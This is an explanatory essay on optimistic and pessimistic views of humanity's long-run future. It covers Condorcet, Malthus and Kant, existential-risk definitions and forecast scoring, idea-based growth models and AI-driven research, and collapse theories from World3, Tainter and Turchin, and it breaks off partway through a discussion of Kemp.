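# Optimism and pessimism about humanity's long-run future: the arguments and the forecasts

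## The questions in dispute and the terms needed to state them

Optimism and pessimism about humanity's long-run future are views about how civilisation will fare over decades, centuries or longer. Philosophers have argued about this since the eighteenth century, and economists, historians and professional forecasters later joined them. Four positions dominate the argument today. Believers in continued progress expect knowledge and wealth to keep improving life, much as they have for the past two centuries. Theorists of decline expect civilisation to run into limits, or to break down as earlier societies did. Many writers on catastrophic risk expect both more prosperity and more danger, because the same technologies produce both. Some philosophers think humanity will probably survive but doubt that the survivors will achieve more than a fraction of what they could.

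### Three questions under one word

Some of the confusion arises because "optimism" can mean believing that humanity will survive, that life will get better, or that the future will be good on the whole. A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. Someone may expect incomes and lifespans to rise for the next hundred years and still see a serious chance that a war or an engineered disease will wipe out humanity. Someone else may feel sure that people will still exist in ten thousand years but expect their lives to be bad.

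Whether life gets better depends on the standard used to judge it. The historian J.B. Bury defined the idea of progress in 1920 as the belief that civilisation "has moved, is moving, and will move in a desirable direction". Philosophy Now's *The Enticing Light of Progress* points out that this depends on what counts as "desirable": Jean-Jacques Rousseau was horrified to find a knitting factory in a pasture he loved. Judging whether the future is good on the whole also requires a comparison, which could be with the present, with no future at all, or with the best that people could have achieved.

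The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Better Futures* (2025), judges the future against the best that people could achieve. He separates "surviving", the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, from "flourishing", the value of the future if it does, as a share of the best feasible one. He puts surviving above 80% and flourishing below 10%. That makes him fairly optimistic about survival, though his estimate allows up to a one-in-five chance of losing nearly everything, and pessimistic about how good the future will be. He adds that a future could be wonderful compared with today's world and still fall far short of the best feasible one.

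His numbers also illustrate the difference between a likely outcome and an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the 80% and 10% are exact and a failure to survive is worth nothing, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the value of the best feasible future. Survival is the likely outcome, but the 8% is an average, and perhaps no actual future would be worth that amount. The 10% is also an average, taken over all the futures in which humanity survives. It would be the same if every such future were worth 10% of the best feasible one, or if nine in ten were worth nothing and the tenth were as good as the best.

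Decisions often depend on the expected value. MacAskill calculates from the same figures that making survival certain would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future (0.2 × 0.1), while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9). An unlikely event can also dominate a decision if the stakes are high enough, so it is consistent to think extinction improbable and still spend a career trying to prevent it.

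Hoping for an outcome is different from forecasting it. A forecast gives an event a probability, and later events can show that the forecast was poor. A person can hope for something while giving it one chance in ten. Émile Torres, a historian of ideas about human extinction, uses the term "existential mood" for something between the two. *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres 2026) describes it as a mood of the times that arises from the answers people take for granted about whether extinction is possible, how probable it is, and whether the danger is growing. People who share such a mood rarely put numbers on those answers, which makes them hard to check.

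### From the belief in progress to the study of extinction

In 1783 the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn argued that individuals may improve morally but that humankind as a whole only "continually fluctuates within fixed limits". Immanuel Kant disagreed. According to Merritt's *Mendelssohn and Kant on Human Progress*, Kant sorted the possible views into steady decline, steady improvement and endless oscillation, and attributed the last to Mendelssohn. He rejected steady decline because, if it were true, humanity would already have destroyed itself. Merritt remarks that Kant ignores the possibility that humanity is now in the process of destroying itself.

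*Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) is less optimistic than Kant's reputation suggests. It starts from what he calls "unsocial sociability": people need one another's company but also want everything their own way. The resulting rivalry makes them overcome laziness and develop their talents. Between states it leads to war, and the misery and expense of war eventually drive governments into a league under common law. Kant thought that history "permits us to hope", but he considered the people of his day civilised and still far from moral, and he took seriously the possibility that discord would end by "annihilating civilization".

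The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* entry favours reading Kant as recommending that we believe *as if* progress were nature's plan, so that hope and responsible action remain possible. Other scholars think he meant the plan literally. On the "as if" reading, Kant was not making a forecast, so a bad century gives no reason to drop the belief.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician writing during the Terror, called human perfectibility "truly indefinite" in *Progress of the Human Mind*. Keith Michael Baker, who translated part of the book as *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, prefers "betterment" because the English word "perfectibility" now suggests a final state of perfection. Condorcet argues from experience in the closing chapter, published in English as *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*. He reasons that we predict natural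 events from past regularities even when we do not know the laws behind them, and that human faculties also develop with some regularity. Past progress therefore supports a conjecture about the future, held with no more certainty than the observations allow. He expected inequality between nations to disappear, inequality within each nation to shrink, and human beings themselves to improve.

Condorcet held that progress would never reverse as long as no "general cataclysm" struck and humanity kept its present faculties and resources. He was optimistic that life would improve, but he assumed that humanity would survive. He also did not expect everyone to share in the improvement. He wrote that some nomadic and "savage" peoples might dwindle and disappear as civilised nations pushed them back, and he did not count this against his forecast.

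He also raised the most damaging objection to his own theory, which was that if better farming and industry let each generation grow larger, population might eventually outrun food, and people might slide back into barbarism or alternate forever between good times and bad. He answered that this moment was so far off that nobody could guess what science would be able to do by then. He also argued that by the time it came, people would understand that they had a duty to give children happiness and not merely existence, and would have fewer of them.

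Thomas Malthus rejected both answers in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He argued that population grows geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) while food grows only arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). Population therefore always presses on the food supply, and famine, disease and restraint had held it down throughout history. Malthus thought the limit that Condorcet had placed in the distant future was already in force. The radical writer William Godwin later replied to Malthus, with more faith in people's capacity to limit their own numbers. Theorists of limits to growth have drawn on Malthus ever since.

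Confidence in progress nonetheless survived into the twentieth century. The economist John Maynard Keynes (quoted in Pinkard's *Freedom and Inertia*) described the years before 1914 as an "economic Eldorado" in which an ordinary comfortable life surpassed that of the monarchs of other ages. After the First World War, the poet Valéry (1919) wrote in *On European Civilization and the European Mind* that modern civilisations had learned that they were "mortal like the others". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the world wars, the colonial conquests and the damage to the environment made it seem naïve to believe that progress was even possible. In the past decade or so, philosophers have taken up a more modest version of the idea, in which progress may happen in one place and not another, and may reverse.

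Valéry was thinking of civilisations, which other civilisations can replace. The idea that the whole species might disappear permanently has a separate history. According to Torres, nearly everyone in the West believed for most of its history that humanity was indestructible. In some ancient cosmologies humans disappeared and returned in the next cycle, while Christian doctrine ruled out even a temporary absence. *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) traces the first naturalistic speculation about extinction to the eighteenth century, when many still assumed that humans would evolve again. In the 1770s Baron d'Holbach wrote that if the Earth were destroyed, our species would be irreversibly lost with it. Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* followed in 1826. In the 1850s physicists gave extinction a scientific basis when they realised that the second law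 of thermodynamics meant the Earth would eventually become uninhabitable, though not soon.

Nuclear weapons turned extinction into a question of policy. In Moynihan's timeline, Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) stressed what it would mean to cut off humanity's entire future, and Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) clarified why the death of everyone is a special kind of moral loss. John Leslie published a book on the science and ethics of extinction in 1996, and Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. By the time Toby Ord's *The Precipice* appeared in 2020, the subject had its own research centres.

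### Catastrophe, existential catastrophe and collapse

Forecasting researchers commonly define a *global catastrophe* as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Today that would mean more than 800 million deaths. The Black Death very probably qualifies, based on Moynihan's figure of up to 200 million deaths in a world population of perhaps half a billion.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if it killed no one. MacAskill reserves the term for a near-total loss of value. A future stuck for ever at 10% of its potential therefore counts as survival under his definition but as an existential catastrophe under the broader one. As a result, two authors who expect the same future can publish very different figures for "existential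 risk".

Torres distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which our species disappears forever, from "final" extinction, in which it also leaves no worthy successors. People who would welcome the right kind of successors may fear only final extinction.

*Collapse* means a rapid and lasting loss of a society's political order, population or complexity. The usual example is the western Roman Empire. A collapse need not be global or permanent, but it could become an existential catastrophe if nobody ever recovered from it. Around 1930 the biologist J.B.S. Haldane noted that survivors might not build an advanced civilisation again.

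### Stating a forecast and scoring it

A forecaster usually begins with a *base rate*, the frequency of an event in comparable cases. Those cases form the *reference class*, and much of the disagreement starts with choosing them. In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts and non-experts how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power. India, Pakistan and North Korea did so by 2022, which gives a base rate of 14%. The rate drops to about 1.5% if the reference class is all 200 or so of the world's states. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues note in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that it is easy to shrink a base rate by adding Iceland and Fiji to the list.

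Choosing a reference class is even harder for the long-run future. Humans have never gone extinct, so the base rate from human history is zero, but nobody thinks this settles how likely extinction is. Condorcet used the growth of knowledge up to his own time as his reference class, while a theorist of collapse will point to fallen empires.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, a fifth of the events they call 20% likely happen. Calibration alone shows little skill, because anyone who knows the base rate can achieve it by forecasting that rate every time. A good forecaster also gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

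The *Brier score* rewards both skills. For a single question it is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% probability scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

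Suppose that one event in ten occurs. A forecaster who says 10% each time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09. Another who says 60% for the event that occurs and 5% for the other nine scores about 0.02. A third who says 0% each time scores 0.10, barely worse than the first. When events are rare, the score barely distinguishes a sensible small probability from a careless zero. "Superforecasters" are people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve soon.

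*Cumulative risk* is the chance that something happens at least once over a period. In 1796 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace said of collisions with comets that the probability was low but would accumulate over long stretches of time. If the risk is a constant f each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one occurrence in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

The term (1 − f) is the chance of getting through one year, and (1 − f)^T is the chance of getting through T years. A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war becomes 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%, over a century. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common but mistaken shortcuts, adding the yearly figures, which gives 100% and is too high, and averaging them, which gives 1% and is far too low. People tend to underestimate how fast risk builds up.

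By the same formula, an 80% chance of surviving a century corresponds to a constant yearly risk of about 0.22%. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be 0.8^10, or about 11%. Anyone who expects humanity to last for many thousands of years therefore has to believe that the yearly risk is already tiny or will fall.

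## The case that civilisation will keep improving

Most arguments for continued progress concern knowledge and living standards, and like Condorcet's they largely assume that humanity will survive. Optimists usually start from the record of the past two centuries, which a later section examines. But the improvement could stop, so the more careful optimists also try to explain what caused it and why that cause should keep working. The economist Julian Simon based his explanation on prices, the physicist David Deutsch on the reach of knowledge, the economist Paul Romer on the unusual properties of ideas, and the psychologist Steven Pinker on institutions that catch mistakes.

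### Scarcity and substitutes

Simon thought that Malthus had misjudged how population growth affects resources. In the APS's *Resources and Population*, an article for physicists, he argues that when more people with higher incomes want a material, it runs short and its price rises. The higher price gives people a reason to look for new deposits, or for another way of doing the same job. Most of them fail, but eventually some succeed.

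Simon's boldest claim was that, after a period of adjustment, a shortage leaves people better off than if it had never happened, because they keep the cheaper source or the substitute. *Julian Simon, Optimist and Critic of Env. Pessimism*, a set of university notes, illustrates this with the copper in communication wires. Miners can search more widely for copper and extract it more efficiently, manufacturers can recycle it or use less, and inventors can replace it.

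In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), Julian Simon saw no physical or economic reason why human resourcefulness could not "forever continue to respond to impending shortages" (quoted in Pooley and Tupy 2018). He argued that people are the ultimate resource, and that although a larger population causes shortages in the short run, it also has more people to solve them.

Simon's argument depends on talented people having economic freedom and security, according to Schweitzer Online's summary of the book. MasterResource, a blog sympathetic to Simon, suggests that mineral prices in the early twenty-first century would have led him to examine this condition further, by studying how governments restrict access to deposits and how instability reduces production. The theory also works best for things that people buy and sell. Nobody pays a market price for a stable climate, so climate damage does not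 by itself create a financial reward for inventing a remedy.

### Knowledge and the correction of mistakes

Deutsch's argument depends on knowledge rather than markets. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, an interview by the science writer John Horgan, Deutsch defined optimism as the proposition that "all evils are due to a lack of knowledge", and that people can attain this knowledge. Quillette's *The Unconstrained Vision of David Deutsch* (2019) summarises the underlying claim about physics, that any physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of physics or achievable with the right knowledge.

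Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they know how. He reasons that if the laws allowed a cure for ageing but no amount of knowledge could produce one, that permanent failure would be a regularity in nature, and regularities have explanations. The explanation would be a law of nature or follow from one, so the laws would forbid the cure after all.

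Even if this is right, we can't tell from it how long the search will take. It also applies to harmful knowledge, since physics permits engineered plagues as well as cures. The astrophysicist Martin Rees debated Deutsch in 2015, and organism.earth's *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015) describes Rees as an optimist about technology but a pessimist about politics. People may know how to prevent a disaster and still fail to cooperate. Deutsch can answer that they don't know how to cooperate, but then every failure counts as ignorance, and it is hard to see what would refute him.

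Pinker draws on Deutsch in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) but puts more weight on institutions. Individuals reason badly and defend their mistakes, so he credits progress to science, the media and democratic government, which let other people point those mistakes out. Deutsch shares this view. Chicken for the Soul's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2017), a reader's notes on Deutsch's book, reduces progress to "creative conjectures + rational criticism" and applies this to democracy, where voters can replace a bad leader and try another.

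Societies can learn from their mistakes, which is a reason to expect improvement even though people keep making them. However, a society has to survive a mistake to learn from it, so this reasoning does not cover mistakes that would kill everyone.

### Ideas that everyone can use at once

Paul Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for work that put ideas at the centre of growth theory. His *Nobel Lecture* describes a contest between the "dismal Malthusian economics of objects" and the economics of ideas. Objects are "rival", meaning that one person's use gets in the way of another's, while ideas are "nonrival". The economist Charles Jones illustrates the difference in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022). Giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once.

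Because everyone can use the same idea, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head. An extra person leaves everyone else with a little less land and machinery, but may think of something they can all use. Julian Simon had made much the same argument about population, and growth theory puts it in a form that economists can use in calculations.

In Jones's version, people produce new ideas according to

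g_A = R^λ / A^β

Here A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make people, g_A is its yearly growth rate, and R is the number of researchers. If the exponent λ (lambda) is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, growth rises by less because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers can keep the stock growing at a constant rate forever, but if β is above zero, the growth rate they produce falls over time.

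For growth to stay steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must rise at the same pace. In the long run researchers can multiply only as fast as the population, which grows at a rate n, so the stock of ideas grows at λn/β. One more number, σ (sigma), converts ideas into income: when the stock of ideas grows by 1%, income per person grows by σ%. Long-run growth in income per person is therefore

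g = γ × n, where γ = λσ/β

Jones takes λ and σ as 1 and β as about 3, which makes γ about one third. So if the population grows by 1% a year, income per person grows by about a third of a percent a year. American incomes have grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. At 2% a year, people become about seven times as rich in a century, while at a third of a percent they become about 40% richer.

To explain the gap, Jones splits American growth since the 1950s into its sources.

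| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| More people doing research, as a share of the population | 0.7 | The share cannot pass 100% |
| More years of education | 0.5 | People cannot spend their whole lives in school |
| Better use of talent and capital | 0.3 | Ends once nothing is misused |
| More people in work, as a share of the population | 0.2 | The share cannot pass 100% |
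| Population growth | 0.3 | None, as long as the population grows |

Only the last source can continue indefinitely, and it accounts for less than a fifth of the total. On this reading, much of the growth that optimists extrapolate came from changes that can happen only once. Jones calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and he assumes the value of γ instead of measuring it. He also accepts that the temporary sources could last another 50 or even 100 years. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people, and women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016. If China, India and other countries eventually tripled the number of researchers, incomes would be about 44% higher in the long run, according to the same equation.

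### Ideas are getting harder to find

Everything above depends on β being greater than zero. The main evidence for that is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with the resulting improvement across industries, products and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Companies kept up this pace for decades by hiring more researchers, and each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many as it did in the early 1970s.

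The rate at which ideas get harder to find, β, varies widely. In Jones's summary of the estimates, β is about 0.2 for computer chips, 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields, and about 3 for the American economy as a whole.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether progress should be judged against constant percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues use that standard, which requires researchers to achieve ever larger absolute gains. The objection is a good one for chips, where β is 0.2 and absolute gains of a fixed size have become easier. It fails for the whole economy, where β is estimated at about 3, because absolute gains of a fixed size get harder when β is above 1.

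So growth requires an ever larger research workforce, and that workforce is growing more slowly than before. In the rich countries of the OECD, research employment grew by 4.1% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.8% a year from 2003 to 2018. Including China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, though Jones is unsure how much Chinese research produces new ideas and how much helps China catch up.

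### Fewer people, fewer ideas

If people are the ultimate resource, a shrinking population is a problem for Simon's theory. Condorcet thought that having fewer children would save humanity from Malthus's trap, but in growth theory it may create a different one. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to hold steady. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) uses United Nations figures in which the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy.

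Jones applies the equation to a falling population. Each generation has fewer researchers than the last, and if ideas are also getting harder to find, growth fades to nothing. Suppose new ideas are raising incomes by 1% a year while the population shrinks by 1% a year. With λ at 1 and γ at one third, incomes eventually settle at (1 + 3)^(1/3), or about 1.6 times today's level. Other plausible values of λ and γ give 1.9 times. Even if ideas do not get harder to find, incomes stop growing at 2.7 times today's level. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, in which living standards stagnate "for a population that vanishes".

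This result is gloomy, although everyone in the model is richer than people are today. If societies also forget what they know, as some past civilisations did, living standards fall. In a version where families choose how many children to have, a society that waits too long to encourage births can reach a point where even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet.

Jones says that his results are "not a forecast". Fertility could recover as groups with large families come to make up more of the population, or medicine could end death from ageing and disease. He also names artificial intelligence as a way to avoid the outcome he describes.

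### Machines as researchers

If machines can do research, research effort, R, no longer depends on the size of the population. With γ at one third, new ideas alone could sustain 2% growth if R grew by 6% a year, doubling about every 12 years. That is more than twice as fast as research employment has recently grown in rich countries, but computing capacity can grow much faster than a population.

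The best-known case that AI could keep civilisation improving is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His central prediction is that biology and medicine would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years (quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024).

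He accepts that intelligence has limits, because cells take time to grow, clinical trials take years, some data do not exist and some systems are too chaotic to predict. But he argues that roughly one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing, drives perhaps more than half of all progress in biology, and he thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.

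The CRISPR example is persuasive, but its success is seen in hindsight, and for every neglected idea that worked there may be many that were not worth pursuing. Bloom and colleagues also found research getting harder in medicine, including on cancer and heart disease. In Jones's equation, a single tenfold increase in research effort eventually slightly more than doubles incomes, and then growth falls back. A lasting acceleration requires research effort to keep growing quickly.

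There is no longer much doubt that AI can do original research. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026 to a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats the result as proof that AI can make "highly significant contributions to research mathematics". But Amodei's limits matter least in mathematics, because proving a theorem does not require waiting for cells to grow. The result is therefore better evidence that AI can produce new ideas than that medicine will advance ten times as fast.

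The same problem arises for the economy as a whole. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so output depends on the "weak links", the tasks that improve most slowly. Jones (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026) points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

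When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume instead that the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. These results differ so much that the model is of little use as a forecast. Jones and Tonetti also call their numbers preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated in the past.

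AI might only keep growth from slowing. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that American growth stayed at about 2% as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Perhaps it took inventions of that size just to sustain that rate. If AI is the next such invention, it would answer the two objections for a few decades, but lives would improve no faster than before.

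### Who predicts improvement

Simon predicted that material conditions would keep getting better for most people, in most countries, most of the time, indefinitely. He also bet on metal prices and, according to Econlib, won.

Deutsch refuses to predict the future, and in a passage from his book, reproduced in webeng.co's *The Principle of Optimism*, he calls optimism "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". He illustrates this with a story, printed in New York Moves, about a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. The prisoner tells a fellow inmate that a lot can happen in a year: the king might die, the prisoner himself might die, or the horse might talk. The prisoner may never find a way out, but he is an optimist because he stays ready for discoveries that nobody can foresee.

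Romer thinks things can get better if people work at solving their problems, a conditional optimism that Brancaccio and Mehta (2018), in *Why Nobel Prize winner Paul Romer sees the economy*, describe as the opposite of complacency. Pinker takes the same view, and repeats Romer's comparison between a child who waits for presents and one who collects wood and nails to build a treehouse. The historian David Christian does not forecast improvement either. In *The Case for Optimism* (2022), he finds grounds for hope in growing international cooperation and the speed with which scientists developed Covid vaccines, but writes that collapse "remains a possibility".

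Amodei makes predictions, but only for a world in which powerful AI arrives and "everything goes right". He is less sure that everything will go right. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he calls it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems are mature enough to handle the power that AI will give them. His medical forecast has a deadline of 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, and he thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026. But people will probably disagree about which system met his description, and so about when the 5 to 10 years began.

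## The case that civilisation will decline or collapse

Most theorists of decline accept that people have grown richer over the past two centuries. They argue that growth creates the conditions that end it, so a long run of success is poor evidence that the success will last. They disagree about the cause. The Limits to Growth, which is based on the World3 computer model, attributes decline to physical limits. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter blames the increasing resources needed to run a complex society. Peter Turchin and Luke Kemp, who both study history with large databases, blame the concentration of wealth and power at the top.

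### Overshoot in World3

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, revived Malthus's argument with a computer model called World3, which simulates the world from 1900 to 2100. The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) lists the model's main variables as population, fertility, mortality, pollution, nonrenewable resources, and industrial output, food and services per person.

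In the "standard run", people carry on much as they did before 1970, which leads to collapse. Industry grows exponentially because people invest part of its output in more industry. They use up the richest mines and wells first, so each tonne of material takes more machinery and energy to extract, leaving less output to invest. Eventually investment can't replace machinery as fast as it wears out, and industry shrinks. Farms lose the fertiliser and fuel that industry supplied, so food production falls too. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls as more people die.

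A hypothetical example shows why growth can turn into decline so quickly. Suppose that each year industrial equipment produces a third of its own value and a fourteenth of it wears out. Society then has to reinvest about 21% of output to replace what wears out. If half the equipment is needed to extract poor ores, the output left for everything else halves, but the same amount of equipment wears out, so replacing it takes about 43% of what is left.

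Condorcet expected people to see the limit coming and have fewer children. In World3, people react too late, because pollution takes years to cause damage and a young population keeps growing even after birth rates fall. Julian Simon would object that the model has no explicit prices. The search for substitutes that he emphasised enters only through the modeller's assumptions about technology.

Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared four World3 scenarios with data on how the world had developed.

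| Scenario | Assumption | Outcome in the model | Match with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Old habits continue | Collapse as resources run short | Not among the closest two |
| Double resources | Old habits continue, with twice as much to extract | Collapse as pollution builds up | Among the closest two |
| Comprehensive technology | Rapid gains in recycling, clean industry and crop yields | Growth stops, then a milder decline | Among the closest two |
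| Stabilised world | Better technology, plus deliberate limits on births and industry | Smallest decline | Furthest away |

In both of the scenarios that fit the data best, growth in food and industrial output stops within about a decade of the study, but only one ends in collapse, so the data could not settle whether collapse is coming. The four scenarios stay close together until about 2020 and then diverge, so a good match up to then shows mainly that World3 can reproduce growth. Earlier comparisons had favoured the standard run, which shows that the ranking can easily change.

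*Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) adjusted the 2005 version of World3 to fit the data better. According to the commentary *What the World3 recalibration proves, and the one thing it cannot*, the team ran the model thousands of times, varying 35 parameters to match eight data series. The recalibrated model still shows overshoot and collapse in the coming decade, as the standard run does, but most variables peak higher and a few years later. To improve the fit, the team had to change some parameters considerably, including the lifetime of industrial equipment and the delay before pollution does harm.

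This is weaker support than it seems, because a model with 35 adjustable numbers can match many rising curves, and all the data come from before the predicted peak. The predicted decline comes from the model's structure, which the recalibration did not change. A better test is now beginning, since the website Resilience dates the fall in industrial output to the mid-2020s and the fall in population to the mid-2030s. Both dates are decades later than those of the famines that the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s.

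### Falling returns to complexity

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter argues that societies can collapse even if the world has not run out of any resource. In his account, societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, laws, specialists and soldiers that take resources to support. They try the easiest and most effective solutions first, so later ones take more resources and achieve less. Eventually, additional complexity uses more resources than it brings in. The society must still maintain what it has already built, which leaves little for emergencies, so a bad harvest or an invasion that it would once have survived can bring it down. By this stage, many people are also better off leaving the system than continuing to support it.

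Rome is his best-known example. Conquest paid for itself while there were rich neighbours to plunder, but afterwards the empire had to pay for garrisons and government in its provinces from ordinary harvests. Emperors paid for emergencies by reducing the silver in the coinage. Later they enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and raised taxes to fund them. Some peasants abandoned their land, which reduced the tax base further.

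Bloom and colleagues found that research keeps getting harder, which gives Tainter's argument a modern example with numbers. But in growth theory, falling returns only slow improvement. Tainter's stronger conclusion requires the burden of complexity to exceed its benefits. There is no agreed way to measure either for a whole society, and once a state has fallen, a historian can nearly always find that its burdens had been growing.

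A society in this position does not have to collapse, either. In later work Tainter described how the Byzantine Empire, after losing much of its territory in the seventh century, gave soldiers land in place of most of their pay. It simplified its government, survived and eventually expanded again.

### Low wages, surplus elites and state debt

Turchin, who trained as an ecologist, builds on a theory of revolutions by the sociologist Jack Goldstone. In his account, when workers' pay lags behind economic growth, the difference goes to employers and landowners. More people can then afford to join the elite, but the number of powerful positions does not keep up. Ambitious people who miss out turn against those in power, and some of them recruit discontented workers. Meanwhile, the state goes deeper into debt and loses the public's trust.

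Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, express this as a "political stress indicator", Ψ (psi):

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

The first term, mass mobilisation potential, is the product of the share of people who live in cities, the share aged 20 to 29, and 1/w, where w is the average wage divided by GDP per person. The second term, elite mobilisation potential, is (1/ε) × (e/s), where ε is the average elite income divided by GDP per person, e is the elite's share of the population, and s is the number of government employees per person. The last term, state fiscal distress, is national debt as a share of GDP multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

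Because the indicator multiplies its terms, the pressures reinforce one another. If each rises by half, the indicator more than triples. But a state with very little debt can have unhappy workers and quarrelling elites without scoring high.

Falling wages make the elite richer at first and poorer later. In the model, its members divide whatever output the workers do not receive. If the workers' share of output drops from 60% to 50%, the elite's share rises from 40% to 50%, and each member becomes 25% richer. But low wages also increase the number of elite members, and once that number has grown by half, each member is about 17% poorer than at the start. Turchin and Korotayev note that many historical golden ages were golden only for the elites, and in this model such an age leads to a crisis.

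In 2010 Turchin predicted in *Nature* that instability would probably grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. Until then, unrest in these countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years. A decade later Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against a database of riots and anti-government demonstrations with at least 100 participants. Both had become roughly ten times as frequent in the United States since 2010, and Britain showed the same pattern. Unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain. The data ended in 2018, before the pandemic and the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

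This is the best forecasting result for any of these theories, but there are several reasons for caution. Turchin was assessing his own prediction, which had no probability or threshold for success. He and Korotayev compared their database with an independent one only up to 2010, so that comparison doesn't cover the later increase. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations in the United States outnumbered riots by five to one, and an increase in protest is far short of state breakdown.

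It is also unclear which mechanism explains the prediction's success. The original text, as quoted in Mauldin Economics' *This Was All Predicted 10 Years Ago*, also relied on a 50-year cycle of American unrest, a long economic wave and a coming rise in the number of people in their twenties, all of which pointed to about 2020. The simultaneous rise in five countries might reflect similar pressures within each, or a shared cause such as the 2008 financial crisis. The indicator leaves out influences from abroad.

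Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty studies that tested the theory on past crises, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. They concede that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, because he had used some of the same cases to build the theory, but most of the later studies used new data. Even so, studies of crises cannot show how often the same pressures built up without a crisis following.

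Turchin thinks decline is one phase of a cycle and that recovery follows. He believes governments can shorten a crisis by raising wages and reducing competition for elite positions.

### Domination and inequality

Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, agrees that inequality weakens societies but traces inequality to violence. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) objects to calling societies that practised slavery and human sacrifice "civilisations". He calls them "Goliaths", meaning sets of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour.

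In *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer describes the three conditions that let such hierarchies form. The first is food or wealth that rulers can see, store and seize, such as grain. The second is weapons that a small group can monopolise, such as bronze ones. The third is "caged land", which people cannot easily leave, such as farmland between a river and a desert. Elsewhere, early farmers could sometimes walk away from a ruler they disliked.

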